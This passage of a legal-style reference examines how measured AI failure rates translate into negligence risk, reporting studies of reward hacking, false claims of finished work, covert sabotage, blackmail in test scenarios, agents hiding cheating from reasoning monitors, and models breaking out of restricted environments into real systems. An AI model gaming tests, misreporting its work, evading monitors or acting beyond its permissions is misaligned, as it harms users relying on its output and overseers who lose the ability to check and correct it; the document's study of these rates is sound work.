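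The missing figure is how often the model responds badly when a user is in distress. OpenAI has published test rates of this kind. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update cut failures on difficult mental-health conversations from 73% to 7%, and on difficult emotional-reliance conversations from 49% to 2%. These conversations, like OpenAI's other difficult prompts, came from cases its models had handled badly, so the rates are not deployment rates.

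OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies fell by less in live use: about 65% in challenging mental-health conversations and 80% in those involving emotional reliance. Both estimates depend on graders finding very rare conversations, and the clinicians who advised OpenAI agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of the replies they judged.

The improvement did not guarantee lower failure rates in later models. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the deployment rate of emotional-reliance failures rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 turns, and the rate of mental-health failures rose from 3.5 to 5.2. Williams and colleagues' simulation had forecast 10.6 and 3.1, a slight fall in each. A developer relying on that forecast would therefore also need to keep measuring risks like these after release.

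## Reward hacking: test rates and deployment rates

Rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the task, because a model can hack a reward only if the task has a measure of success that the model can satisfy without doing the work. Most chat requests have no obvious measure of this kind, but coding tasks often come with tests that the model can read, edit or work around.

### One model on two sets of tasks

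METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, gives the clearest example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

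Some of the cheating was elaborate. When METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and kept the software from timing the program properly.

METR offers three possible explanations for the gap. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have led o3 to consider doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR connected the model to its tools differently in the two sets of tasks.

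METR's search methods may also have widened the gap. On RE-Bench, staff inspected suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. Reading every run turned up far more cases, because many attempts at cheating had failed and so had not produced a high score. On HCAST, another model picked out suspicious runs for people to check. METR tried both the monitoring model and the search for high scores on runs by an older Claude model, and together the two methods found five cases. The monitoring model missed one of the five and the search for high scores missed two, so the true rates could be well above the published ones.

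METR also had to decide what counted as cheating. In many runs of one task, o3 wrongly assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted these failed attempts as cheating.

A business deciding whether to replace staff with an agent would also want to know how often people cheat. METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way on its tasks, even though it paid people more for better scores. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

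### Asking the model not to cheat

An instruction not to cheat costs almost nothing, so under the Hand formula even a small benefit would justify it. METR tried four additions to the prompt for one task, with 20 runs each, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces the results:

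| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to solve the task the way its designer probably meant | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A request to take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's researchers | 70% |

The 95% rate doesn't prove that the first instruction backfired. With 20 runs, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 92%, and the range for 95% overlaps it. The results show that none of the instructions came close to solving the problem. o3 also seemed to understand what people wanted. METR asked it ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

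A company that deployed o3 on similar work could not show reasonable care just by pointing to an instruction in its prompt. Later models may respond better to such an instruction, so a company would need to test the instruction on the model it uses.

### Cheating on long tasks

Newer models can attempt much longer tasks, and cheating on these tasks has become a serious problem for evaluators. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the rate of cheating on long tasks as a share of the runs that appeared to succeed. This rate is useful to a customer who has just received finished work, but it can be much higher than the rate across all attempts.

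Suppose an agent attempts 100 long tasks, solves 15 honestly and passes 5 by cheating. It has cheated successfully in 5% of its attempts but in 25% of its apparent successes. If harder tasks reduce the honest solutions to 5, cheating's share of apparent successes rises to 50%, even though the agent cheats no more than before.

Some published rates are shares of successful solutions, and others are shares of all attempts. Rogero cites a review of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a standard programming test, conducted by the coding software company Cursor. An auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful solutions, Opus had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out. Rogero also cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, which asks agents to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. The 80%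 includes failed attempts to cheat, which can greatly outnumber successful ones. On a test of web research, Anthropic found 2 successful attempts by Opus 4.6 to recover the answer key and 16 unsuccessful ones.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same software, but its summary does not give a percentage. METR warns that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect the rate. It also estimated the length of tasks that Sol completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. A buyer who relies on a developer's test scores should therefore ask how the developer scored cheating.

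Rogero's review shows no consistent link between how capable models are and how often they cheat. In the Cursor study, more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Another test, ImpossibleBench, found the same pattern, except among Claude models, while a third, SpecBench, found that more capable models cheated less. Models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions, so a clean result on easy tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on difficult ones.

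### Tests that no honest answer can pass

ImpossibleBench avoids many arguments about what counts as cheating by giving each programming problem one test with the wrong expected answer, so correct code always fails it. An honest model can submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A model that passes has usually tampered with the test or written code to produce its wrong answer.

The result is a conditional rate because the model can't both succeed and follow the rules in any of the tasks. To convert it into a deployment rate, we would need to know how often customers' tests contain mistakes that create this conflict, and how often the model would notice them.

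Evaluation awareness is a problem here too. Williams and colleagues' reward-hacking tests of GPT-5.2 included impossible coding tasks. The model's private reasoning contained discussion of how its work was being overseen in 76% of these runs, compared with 0.12% of real ChatGPT traffic. The model may therefore behave differently on a customer's task.

### Agents that see each other's work

Most published rates come from a model working alone, but businesses increasingly use teams of agents that share files and build on each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on problems from ImpossibleBench. The instructions always forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In some experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, and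 this record often showed whether an automatic check had accepted each one.

These were the results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
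| In a team, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat | 34% |

The second row shows how much one apparently harmless sentence can raise the cheating rate. In the same experiment, only 6% of agents cheated when they had an empty team record and did not see that sentence.

A low rate for single agents can therefore conceal a high rate for teams. Suppose 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, independently of one another. The chance that at least one cheats is

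1 − 0.93^16 ≈ 69%

If the automatic check accepts that cheat and the other agents see it, about 94% of them can be expected to cheat in the next round. The 69% figure is probably too high for a real team, because some problems lead to more cheating than others, so the agents' chances of cheating are not independent. But multiplying the single-agent rate by the number of agents gives about one cheat per team, which would badly understate the risk.

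The effect varied greatly between models. Among agents running GPT-4.1, 9% cheated when they had not seen an accepted cheat, and 86% cheated when they had. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, its true cheating rate in this situation could still be about 3.6%, or higher because the 84 runs repeated a smaller number of problems. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may differ in other settings.

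The cheating did not spread on every task either. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each and labelled no work as accepted. The share of agents cheating reached 30% after three further rounds on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The 94% is therefore the rate after an accepted cheat has appeared, and how often that happens in deployed teams is unknown. Even so, the experiments suggest that a developer's single-agent rate may not apply when a business assembles its own team of agents. Warnings from honest agents helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the record had not labelled the cheat as accepted. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted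 only after it passes hidden tests.

### When the measured rate falls

Researchers often detect reward hacking by reading what a model writes as it works. This is effective if the model describes its plans, as o3 usually did. According to Rogero, 72% of cheating runs on another benchmark included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. A monitor that relied on such statements would miss the other 28%.

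Training can make that blind spot larger. Vaid describes a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues based part of the training reward on a monitor's assessment of the agents' written reasoning. Under intense training, the agents kept cheating but hid it in their written reasoning.

Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts before such training, 90 of them openly and 10 without mentioning them. Afterwards, on the same tasks, it takes 36 openly and 20 without mentioning them. Someone who counted only the open shortcuts would report a 60% improvement, although the total fell by 44% and the hidden ones doubled. A model could also take as many shortcuts as before but stop mentioning them, and the measured rate would fall to zero.

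A company that offers a falling rate as evidence of reasonable care should explain how it detected the failures and whether it had trained the model against the signs its detector looks for. METR makes a similar point about Sol. It found the model's fairly obvious misconduct reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI could catch worse behaviour. METR also said that much less visible misconduct in future models might increase its concern.

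### Rates in ChatGPT and in coding tools

The best deployment figures for reward hacking come from ChatGPT. Calculator hacking, the browser misuse described earlier, first appeared with GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, its rate had reached 35.2 per 100,000 turns, or about one turn in 2,800.

OpenAI attributed the behaviour to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool, according to a passage quoted by Jayjader, a commenter on the discussion site Lemmy. In a lawsuit, that explanation might matter more than the rate, because a developer has more control over its training than over what users ask. But a calculation done in a browser may well be correct, so most of these failures probably harmed nobody.

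Williams and colleagues also track "confirmation hacking", in which the model asks for needless confirmation instead of finishing the task. Its rate fell from 45.0 to 17.6 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The other category rose threefold, so the combined rate fell only from 56.0 to 52.8. Reporting only the combined rate would have hidden both changes.

These rates are a poor guide to coding agents. They exclude Codex, and ordinary chats rarely give a model a test to cheat on. Safety training may also work better in chat. Rogero reports that Anthropic found that when learning to reward hack led to wider misconduct, training on human feedback removed that misconduct in casual chats but not in more complex tasks.

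The closest public figures for coding agents come from Zhang, who measured "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens tests or review without permission. This only partly overlaps with reward hacking, because an agent may skip a review just to save time. Severe cases occurred in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions and 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own staff. Zhang also measured false reports of success, which are better classed as deceptive behaviour.

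The 1.9% depends heavily on who contributed sessions. As Zhang notes, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules to break. Many other sessions required no review, so the agent had nothing to evade, but they still counted in the denominator. A second model rechecked every case flagged as severe, which removes false alarms but does not recover missed cases.

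A court considering harm from an agent's faulty code would need to know how often the agent games a check when it has the chance, on the kind of work the customer gave it, and how often the customer's own review catches the result. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mentions more than 100 cheating solutions, but they came from METR's own evaluations rather than customers' work, and it does not give the number of runs. Developers hold records of real coding work that could supply the first rate, though they would still have to find the cheating that the agent did not mention.

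## Deceptive and unauthorised behaviour: test rates and deployment rates

A coding agent that weakens a test and then reports success has both cheated at the task and misled the person who set it. People often use the word "deception" for three kinds of failure that occur at very different rates. A model may make a false statement about its own work, as GPT-5.4 did in roughly one in 400 ChatGPT replies. It may break its instructions and hide the fact, which Anthropic's monitors clearly detected in fewer than one in a million sessions with the company's coding tool. Or it may do serious harm, without hiding it, because the harm seems to help finish a task, as Claude Mythos 5 did in 82% of re-enactments.

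### False statements about the model's own work

Williams and colleagues measured three kinds of false or misleading statement that affect whether a user can rely on a finished answer. The rates are per 100,000 ChatGPT turns.

| What the model did | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have finished a task or answered a question when it had not | 256 | 259 |
| Misstated what a tool had returned, or invented a result | 65 | 207 |
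| Presented uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244 | 247 |

Some replies may fall into more than one category, so the total for GPT-5.4 is between 259 and 713 per 100,000, or between one reply in 386 and one in 140. If an office's use resembles ordinary ChatGPT traffic and its staff send 2,000 messages a day, it could expect about five false claims of finished work daily.

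OpenAI calls the second category "lying about tools". That label could prejudice a jury because it implies intent, but a reply counts whether or not the model intended to mislead. As with calculator hacking, the denominator includes turns in which the model used no tool. If one turn in five used a tool, the rate among those turns would be about 1%.

False reports of success can do more harm in programming, where a user may deploy code without reading it. Zhang counted sessions in which a coding agent severely oversold its work, meaning that it made a false claim that was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. In one example of overselling, an agent failed to convert a test to a new system, deleted the test and reported the conversion as complete. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff.

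The 1.8% is about seven times ChatGPT's 0.26% for unfinished work, but the first is a rate per session and the second a rate per reply. If a session contained ten replies and each had an independent 0.26% chance of a false claim, about 2.6% of sessions would contain at least one. Zhang also counts only severe cases, while Williams and colleagues count all of them. So the figures don't establish whether coding agents are more or less truthful than chatbots. The gap between the two groups of coding users is a better reason for caution, because a company that used the wrong group's rate could be off by a factor of nearly 20.

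### Covert action in invented scenarios

Covert action means breaking a rule or an instruction and concealing it. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* gives average rates of covert action across 24 artificial environments: 5.12% for o3, 2.46% for GPT-5, and 28.36% for a version of GPT-5 without the usual safeguards.

In one of these environments, the model has to report measurements to an auditor, and honest figures could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs when its instructions only gave it a goal, and in 21% when they added that nothing else mattered. o3 did so in 0% and 1% of runs, although on average it acted covertly about twice as often as GPT-5. In a case about falsified safety records, a court that relied on the average would wrongly conclude that o3 was more likely than GPT-5 to falsify them.

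The measured rate depends just as much on how deception is defined. Apollo adopted a stricter definition for one environment, an impossible coding task, and the rate there fell from 57% to 2.1%. If all 24 environments count equally, that change lowered the average by about 2.3 percentage points, almost as much as the 2.46% that remained. No business gives a model these 24 situations in equal shares, so the average is not the deception rate for anyone's actual work.

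The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's blackmail scenario from 2025. Claude Opus 4 worked in a simulated company, where internal emails suggested it would be shut down and revealed an executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model attempted blackmail or other insider misconduct in as many as 96% of tests. That is the highest rate, and the misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Few real deployments combine a threat to the model with a damaging secret and the means to use it.

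Anthropic now says it has completely removed the blackmail behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company attributes the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on survival. The reported removal is good evidence about the blackmail scenario, but a developer can fix a well-known failure without fixing similar ones.

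Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested for related behaviours in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, a model works as a research agent on an AI project whose leader has overruled its objections to the project. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in another 8. In the clearest case, it altered the experiment to do nothing, reported success, and admitted the change only when questioned directly. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never acted covertly in a combined 200 runs, though each interfered openly at least twice.

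Open interference is also unauthorised, but it is less likely to injure anyone, because a team that knows about a change can reverse it. A count that combined open and hidden interference would give Claude Opus 4.6 a rate of 65%, although it hid nothing in any run.

With only 20 runs per model, the 11 covert cases are compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and a model with no covert cases could still have a true rate of about 14%. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they searched for failures and adjusted the scenario mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model's rate may be low only because nobody searched as hard for a version of the scenario in which it fails.

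In some of their other cases, the model was obeying its user. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company mislead investors. It left a suspicious payment to him out of a reply and then deleted the payment from the records. In a similar run, it refused to send a misleading notice. A rate of covert action against users would exclude the first run because the model was following its user's instructions, although an investor who lost money would not care about that distinction.

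### What monitors found in real work

Rates are much lower when researchers monitor real work instead of tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports what an automated monitor found when Anthropic staff used the model before its limited release in April. A completion is a single output from the model.

| Behaviour | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction to finish a task | Below 0.01% of completions |
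| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Below 0.01% of completions |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Below 0.0002% of completions |
| Transferring data without authorisation | Below 0.0002% of completions |
| Covering up a violation | Below one in a million Claude Code transcripts |

Most of the behaviour came from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic found no clear dishonesty or cover-ups in the final version. These rates are not quite deployment rates as defined earlier, because the users were Anthropic's staff and the model was unreleased.

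The change of denominator in the last row matters because an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one session. If a session contained 200 completions, and one completion in 10,000 were an attempt to get round a restriction, about 2% of sessions would contain an attempt. A regular user could therefore meet the failure every few weeks even at a rate "below 0.01%". Anthropic also says that staff saw "a few dozen significant incidents", which gives a better sense of the workload for the people who have to deal with them.

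Attempts to get round restrictions were most common when the model lacked the access it needed or when a fault blocked its work. A customer who gives an agent tight permissions and difficult tasks should expect a higher rate than one who does neither. Anthropic also warns that cover-ups may be more frequent where the opportunity for one is more obvious.

All these rates depend on the monitor. The later monitoring system that would have missed Mythos 5's break-in flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about half when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning. The earlier rates may still be right, but a company that relies on such a monitor should test it with and without the reasoning.

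### The four break-ins

The break-ins described at the start of this reference belong to the third kind of failure, harmful action in pursuit of a task. Each exercise gave the model a fictional target to break into and told it that it had no internet access. Anthropic describes what followed:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside computers installed. It then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
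- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it attacked that company, and in the run Anthropic studied most closely it copied and deleted user data.
- An unreleased research model got into an outsider's system, but stopped when it realised that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to abandon it. The command to stop didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into an outsider's computer.

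That makes seven runs, not counting another incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think that the real internet was part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind. It showed the evidence from the Mythos 5 incident, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and none of the models tried to hide what they had done.

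A rate of "deception" would therefore leave out the most harmful conduct in this part of Anthropic's records. The changed explanation also shows why a court should be careful with a company's first account of an incident, even if that account is honest.

### The re-enactments

Anthropic then built three simulated scenarios. The first was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The second consisted of ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could finish only by probing or crossing the boundary of its restricted environment. The third was a simplified version of an attack that an OpenAI agent, during a test, had carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model misbehaved.

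| Model | Severe harm in an impossible exercise | Attempt to leave a restricted environment | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5's rate ranged from 82% to 0% across three tests of roughly the same fault. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the first scenario, but no better than Opus 4.7, which scored 22% and had attacked a real company in four runs. A developer could not reasonably treat a score in the low thirties as proof that it had solved the problem.

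The company's lawyers would have a good objection to the 82%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated the simulated situation as fake in some way, but in the real incident that assumption was wrong. Hsu and Arnesen found that agents handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in real use, which also suggests that the figure could be too high.

Another of Anthropic's experiments weakens that objection. The researchers replayed the real Mythos 5 incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added evidence that the systems were real. The share of replies acknowledging that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time, the same as without the added evidence. It stopped following the original plan only when told outright that it had reached the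 live public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

### From a conditional rate to an overall rate

A conditional rate becomes an overall rate only when someone multiplies it by how often the triggering situation arises. If the failure never happens without the trigger,

overall rate = (frequency of the trigger) × (conditional rate)

Suppose that one agent task in 10,000 is impossible by permitted means, has unclear limits and has a harmful workaround. A model that does severe harm in 82% of such tasks would do so in about 8 of every 100,000 tasks overall, and a model with a 33% rate would do so in about 3. If only one task in 10 million were of this kind, even the 82% model would do severe harm in only about 8 of every 100 million tasks. The frequency of such tasks can therefore matter far more than the choice of model, and Anthropic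 says it does not have that figure.

Some evidence suggests that part of the trigger was not a rare event. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, reports various configuration errors in the company's test environments that models had made use of, though none led to a break-in outside those environments. The search of 481 million records is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

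"The trigger" is also a bundle of conditions, and changing one can transform the rate. Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident from around the point where the model found the real company:

| What the researchers added | Replays in which the model went on to use the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
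| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

All four are correct conditional rates for the same model at the same moment. The original instructions did not specify which systems the model could attack, so the 69% rate fits the incident best. A customer whose instructions set clear limits can argue for a rate nearer the bottom row.

That argument has a weakness, because reminders wore off. When the researchers told Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since the reminder. The incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so one sentence at the top of the instructions might have little effect by the end. The replays also start with the model already heading towards harm, which probably makes their rates of harmful behaviour higher than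 those of runs that start afresh.

The exercises ran without the protections that Anthropic puts on its released models, so a customer's risk should be lower than the re-enactments suggest. Anthropic's hacking filters would have blocked the three incidents it tested. A separate filter, which checks each action in its coding tool, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. How much lower the risk is depends on which safeguards are running and how the model goes about the task.

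### Why the tests gave no warning

Rarity can't fully explain why Anthropic's pre-release tests missed misconduct this severe, since a model that does severe harm in 82% of runs would have failed almost any test that recreated the situation. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so more runs of the old tests would not have helped.

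The tests were also too short. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company, so a test that ended after 1,000 actions would have recorded good behaviour.

Anthropic knew about part of this gap. In April, it said that it had struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers in its automated audits, so the audits had not shown how severe Mythos Preview's reckless actions could be. It also said that it had caught the model trying to evade network restrictions and reach the internet during training, and that the model succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. A claimant would use both statements to argue that the company should have foreseen trouble from a later model in a long exercise with a faulty connection. The company could reply that it had since widened its tests and that the earlier model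 had used the internet only to complete its tasks. The second reply is rather weak, because the models in the break-ins were also trying to complete their tasks.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model for accepting failure. The second version was trained without them and did slightly worse on safety tests. This was the one faint warning sign in the tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that dropping the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual behaviour. When a test result is too imprecise to distinguish a real decline from chance, "no significant difference" is poor evidence that two versions are equally safe.

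### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic reported further unintended actions during its evaluations and internal use. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit in one of their tools. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact.

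The report's summary lists kinds of behaviour without giving a denominator, but press accounts supply some counts. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the government processed. As with the court filings, nobody can calculate a rate from these counts without knowing how many tasks involved real forms. The 20 applications may also have come from one badly designed task.

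Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal tests. That should prevent more accidents of this kind, but the tests can no longer measure how often models with live access take unintended actions on real websites. If next year's report lists no such actions during those tests, the models may be no safer than before.

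## Turning a failure rate into a probability of injury

Most failures hurt nobody. The 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents filed had no effect, because the government processed none of them. To find P in the Hand formula, a court has to get from the failure to an injury, and that takes several multiplications:

expected injuries = *N* × *f* × *r* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of uses, *f* is the failure rate per use, and *r* is the chance that a failure takes effect, either because someone relies on the output or because the model's action goes through. The last term, *h*, is the chance that someone is then injured.

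Williams and colleagues counted mental-health failures in ChatGPT, meaning replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. GPT-5.4's rate was 5.2 per 100,000 turns, so a billion turns would contain about 52,000 of these replies. If, to use two invented figures, one in five changed what the user did and one in 1,000 of those changes led to an injury, the expected number of injuries would be 52,000 × 0.2 × 0.001, or about 10.

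### Measured links and guessed links

Developers know *N* from their own records, while outsiders usually have to estimate it from published user numbers. Researchers have measured *f* for many kinds of failure, but those measurements have the errors described earlier.

Safeguards outside the model can stop some failures before they reach anyone. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that its pre-release forecasts cover the model alone, and that it expects lower rates in production because of its other protections. It forecast that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000 in ChatGPT. That figure may include replies that a filter blocked, but a company that wants credit for its filters should show how many failures they stop.

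Hardly anyone has measured *r*, which often depends more on the customer than on the model. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI tool to read patients' scans. A doctor who examines every scan may still catch a tumour that the tool misses, but one who opens only the flagged scans will not. The patient may not know that the tool exists. Herbosch points out that checking every output could in theory prevent the damage, but would remove much of the reason for using the tool. With an agent that deletes files, *r* can be close to 1, because the deletion happens before anyone can check.

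Sharma and colleagues came closest to measuring how often chatbot failures lead to injury. They searched for signs that Claude's users had acted on distorted beliefs, but probably missed many cases.

A fall in *f* can also raise *r*, because people may check a tool less once they trust it. If a new model fails half as often but users let through three times the share of its failures, injuries rise by 50%.

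The last link, *h*, is mostly guesswork outside fields that keep their own records. A hospital may be able to estimate how much worse patients do when doctors find a tumour six months late. It would need a separate estimate for false alarms, which usually lead to an unnecessary follow-up, so a single error rate for the tool is of little use here.

For chatbots, *h* also has to exclude injuries that would have happened anyway. Suppose 3% of users who received a reply reinforcing a delusion came to harm within a year, compared with 2% of similar users who received no such reply. The replies account for at most one percentage point of the 3%. Even that comparison is doubtful, because users who receive such replies may have been more unwell to begin with.

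These uncertainties multiply. Suppose that *r* could be anywhere from 2% to 100%, and that *h* could be ten times higher or lower than the guess above. The estimate of 10 injuries per billion turns could then be anywhere from 0.1 to about 500 per billion. Measuring *f* more precisely would barely narrow that range. An expert who presents the product as a single figure should therefore say where each factor came from and how much the result changes when the guesses change.

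### Why a 5% risk can describe nobody

Someone who has 1,000 turns with ChatGPT in a year would seem to have about a 5% chance of meeting at least one mental-health failure:

1 − (1 − 0.000052)^1,000 ≈ 5.1%

This assumes that every turn carries the same risk, but a model can reinforce a delusion only when the user has expressed one. A person who asks for recipes or spreadsheet help therefore faces almost no risk. OpenAI estimates that about one user in 1,400 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

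The table compares two hypothetical groups, each with a million users. Every user has 1,000 turns a year, and each group has 52,000 failures in total.

| | Failures spread evenly | 90% of failures fall on 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure, for a user in the high-risk 1% | 5.1% | 99% |
| Chance of at least one failure, for anyone else | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Users who meet at least one failure | about 51,000 | about 15,000 |

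The rate per turn is the same in both columns, but nobody in the second has a 5% risk. Clustering there reduces the number of people affected by more than two-thirds, while the high-risk users are almost certain to experience a failure and average nearly five each.

Other failures can cluster in the same way, as the severe cases of monitor evasion did in Zhang's study of coding agents.

Failures may also cluster within a conversation. Once a model has endorsed a delusion, that reply becomes part of the text it responds to next. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI says its offline tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. For later models, OpenAI added simulated conversations that develop in response to the model's answers, because some problems may appear only over a long exchange.

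Williams and colleagues had their graders label only the final reply in each sampled conversation, so their rate can't be used to tell whether 52,000 failures would occur in 52,000 conversations with one failure each or 5,200 conversations with ten. The difference matters for *h* because ten replies in a row telling a frightened man that his neighbours are spying on him are probably more dangerous than one such reply to each of ten people.

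A claimant who was already unwell should therefore ask for the failure rate among users in a similar condition, which usually only the developer can calculate. Whether the court should use that rate depends on what the developer could tell about its users. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that, when deciding breach, American courts look at what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. A company that could have recognised high-risk users from their messages can't defend itself with the average rate. If it had no reasonable way to identify those users, it could still have known that such a group existed, but it would have had to protect them through changes that affected everyone.

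### The risk to one user and the risk across all users

Suppose the billion turns in the first example came from a million users in one year. With about 10 expected injuries, the average user has roughly a one in 100,000 chance of being hurt that year, while the chance that at least one user is hurt is over 99.99%. A court could plausibly use either figure as P.

One argument for using the individual's risk is that negligence is a wrong to a particular person. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a passenger's package, which unexpectedly contained fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to her. Using the total risk also seems to penalise a company for having more customers. If two companies sell the same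 model and one has 100 times as many customers, it will have about 100 times as many injuries, even though each of its customers is just as safe.

The argument for using the total risk across all users is that the developer exposed them all through one decision, to release the model. Abungu describes the breach question as how likely it was, from a reasonable person's position, that the defendant's actions might result in injury. If the action is the release, the answer has to cover all the users. Judge Andrews took a similarly broad view in his *Palsgraf* dissent, arguing that people owe a general duty of care and that the limits belong under proximate cause. A rule that considered only individual risk would also let a company injure hundreds of people a year without being considered careless, as long as the risk to each person was small enough.

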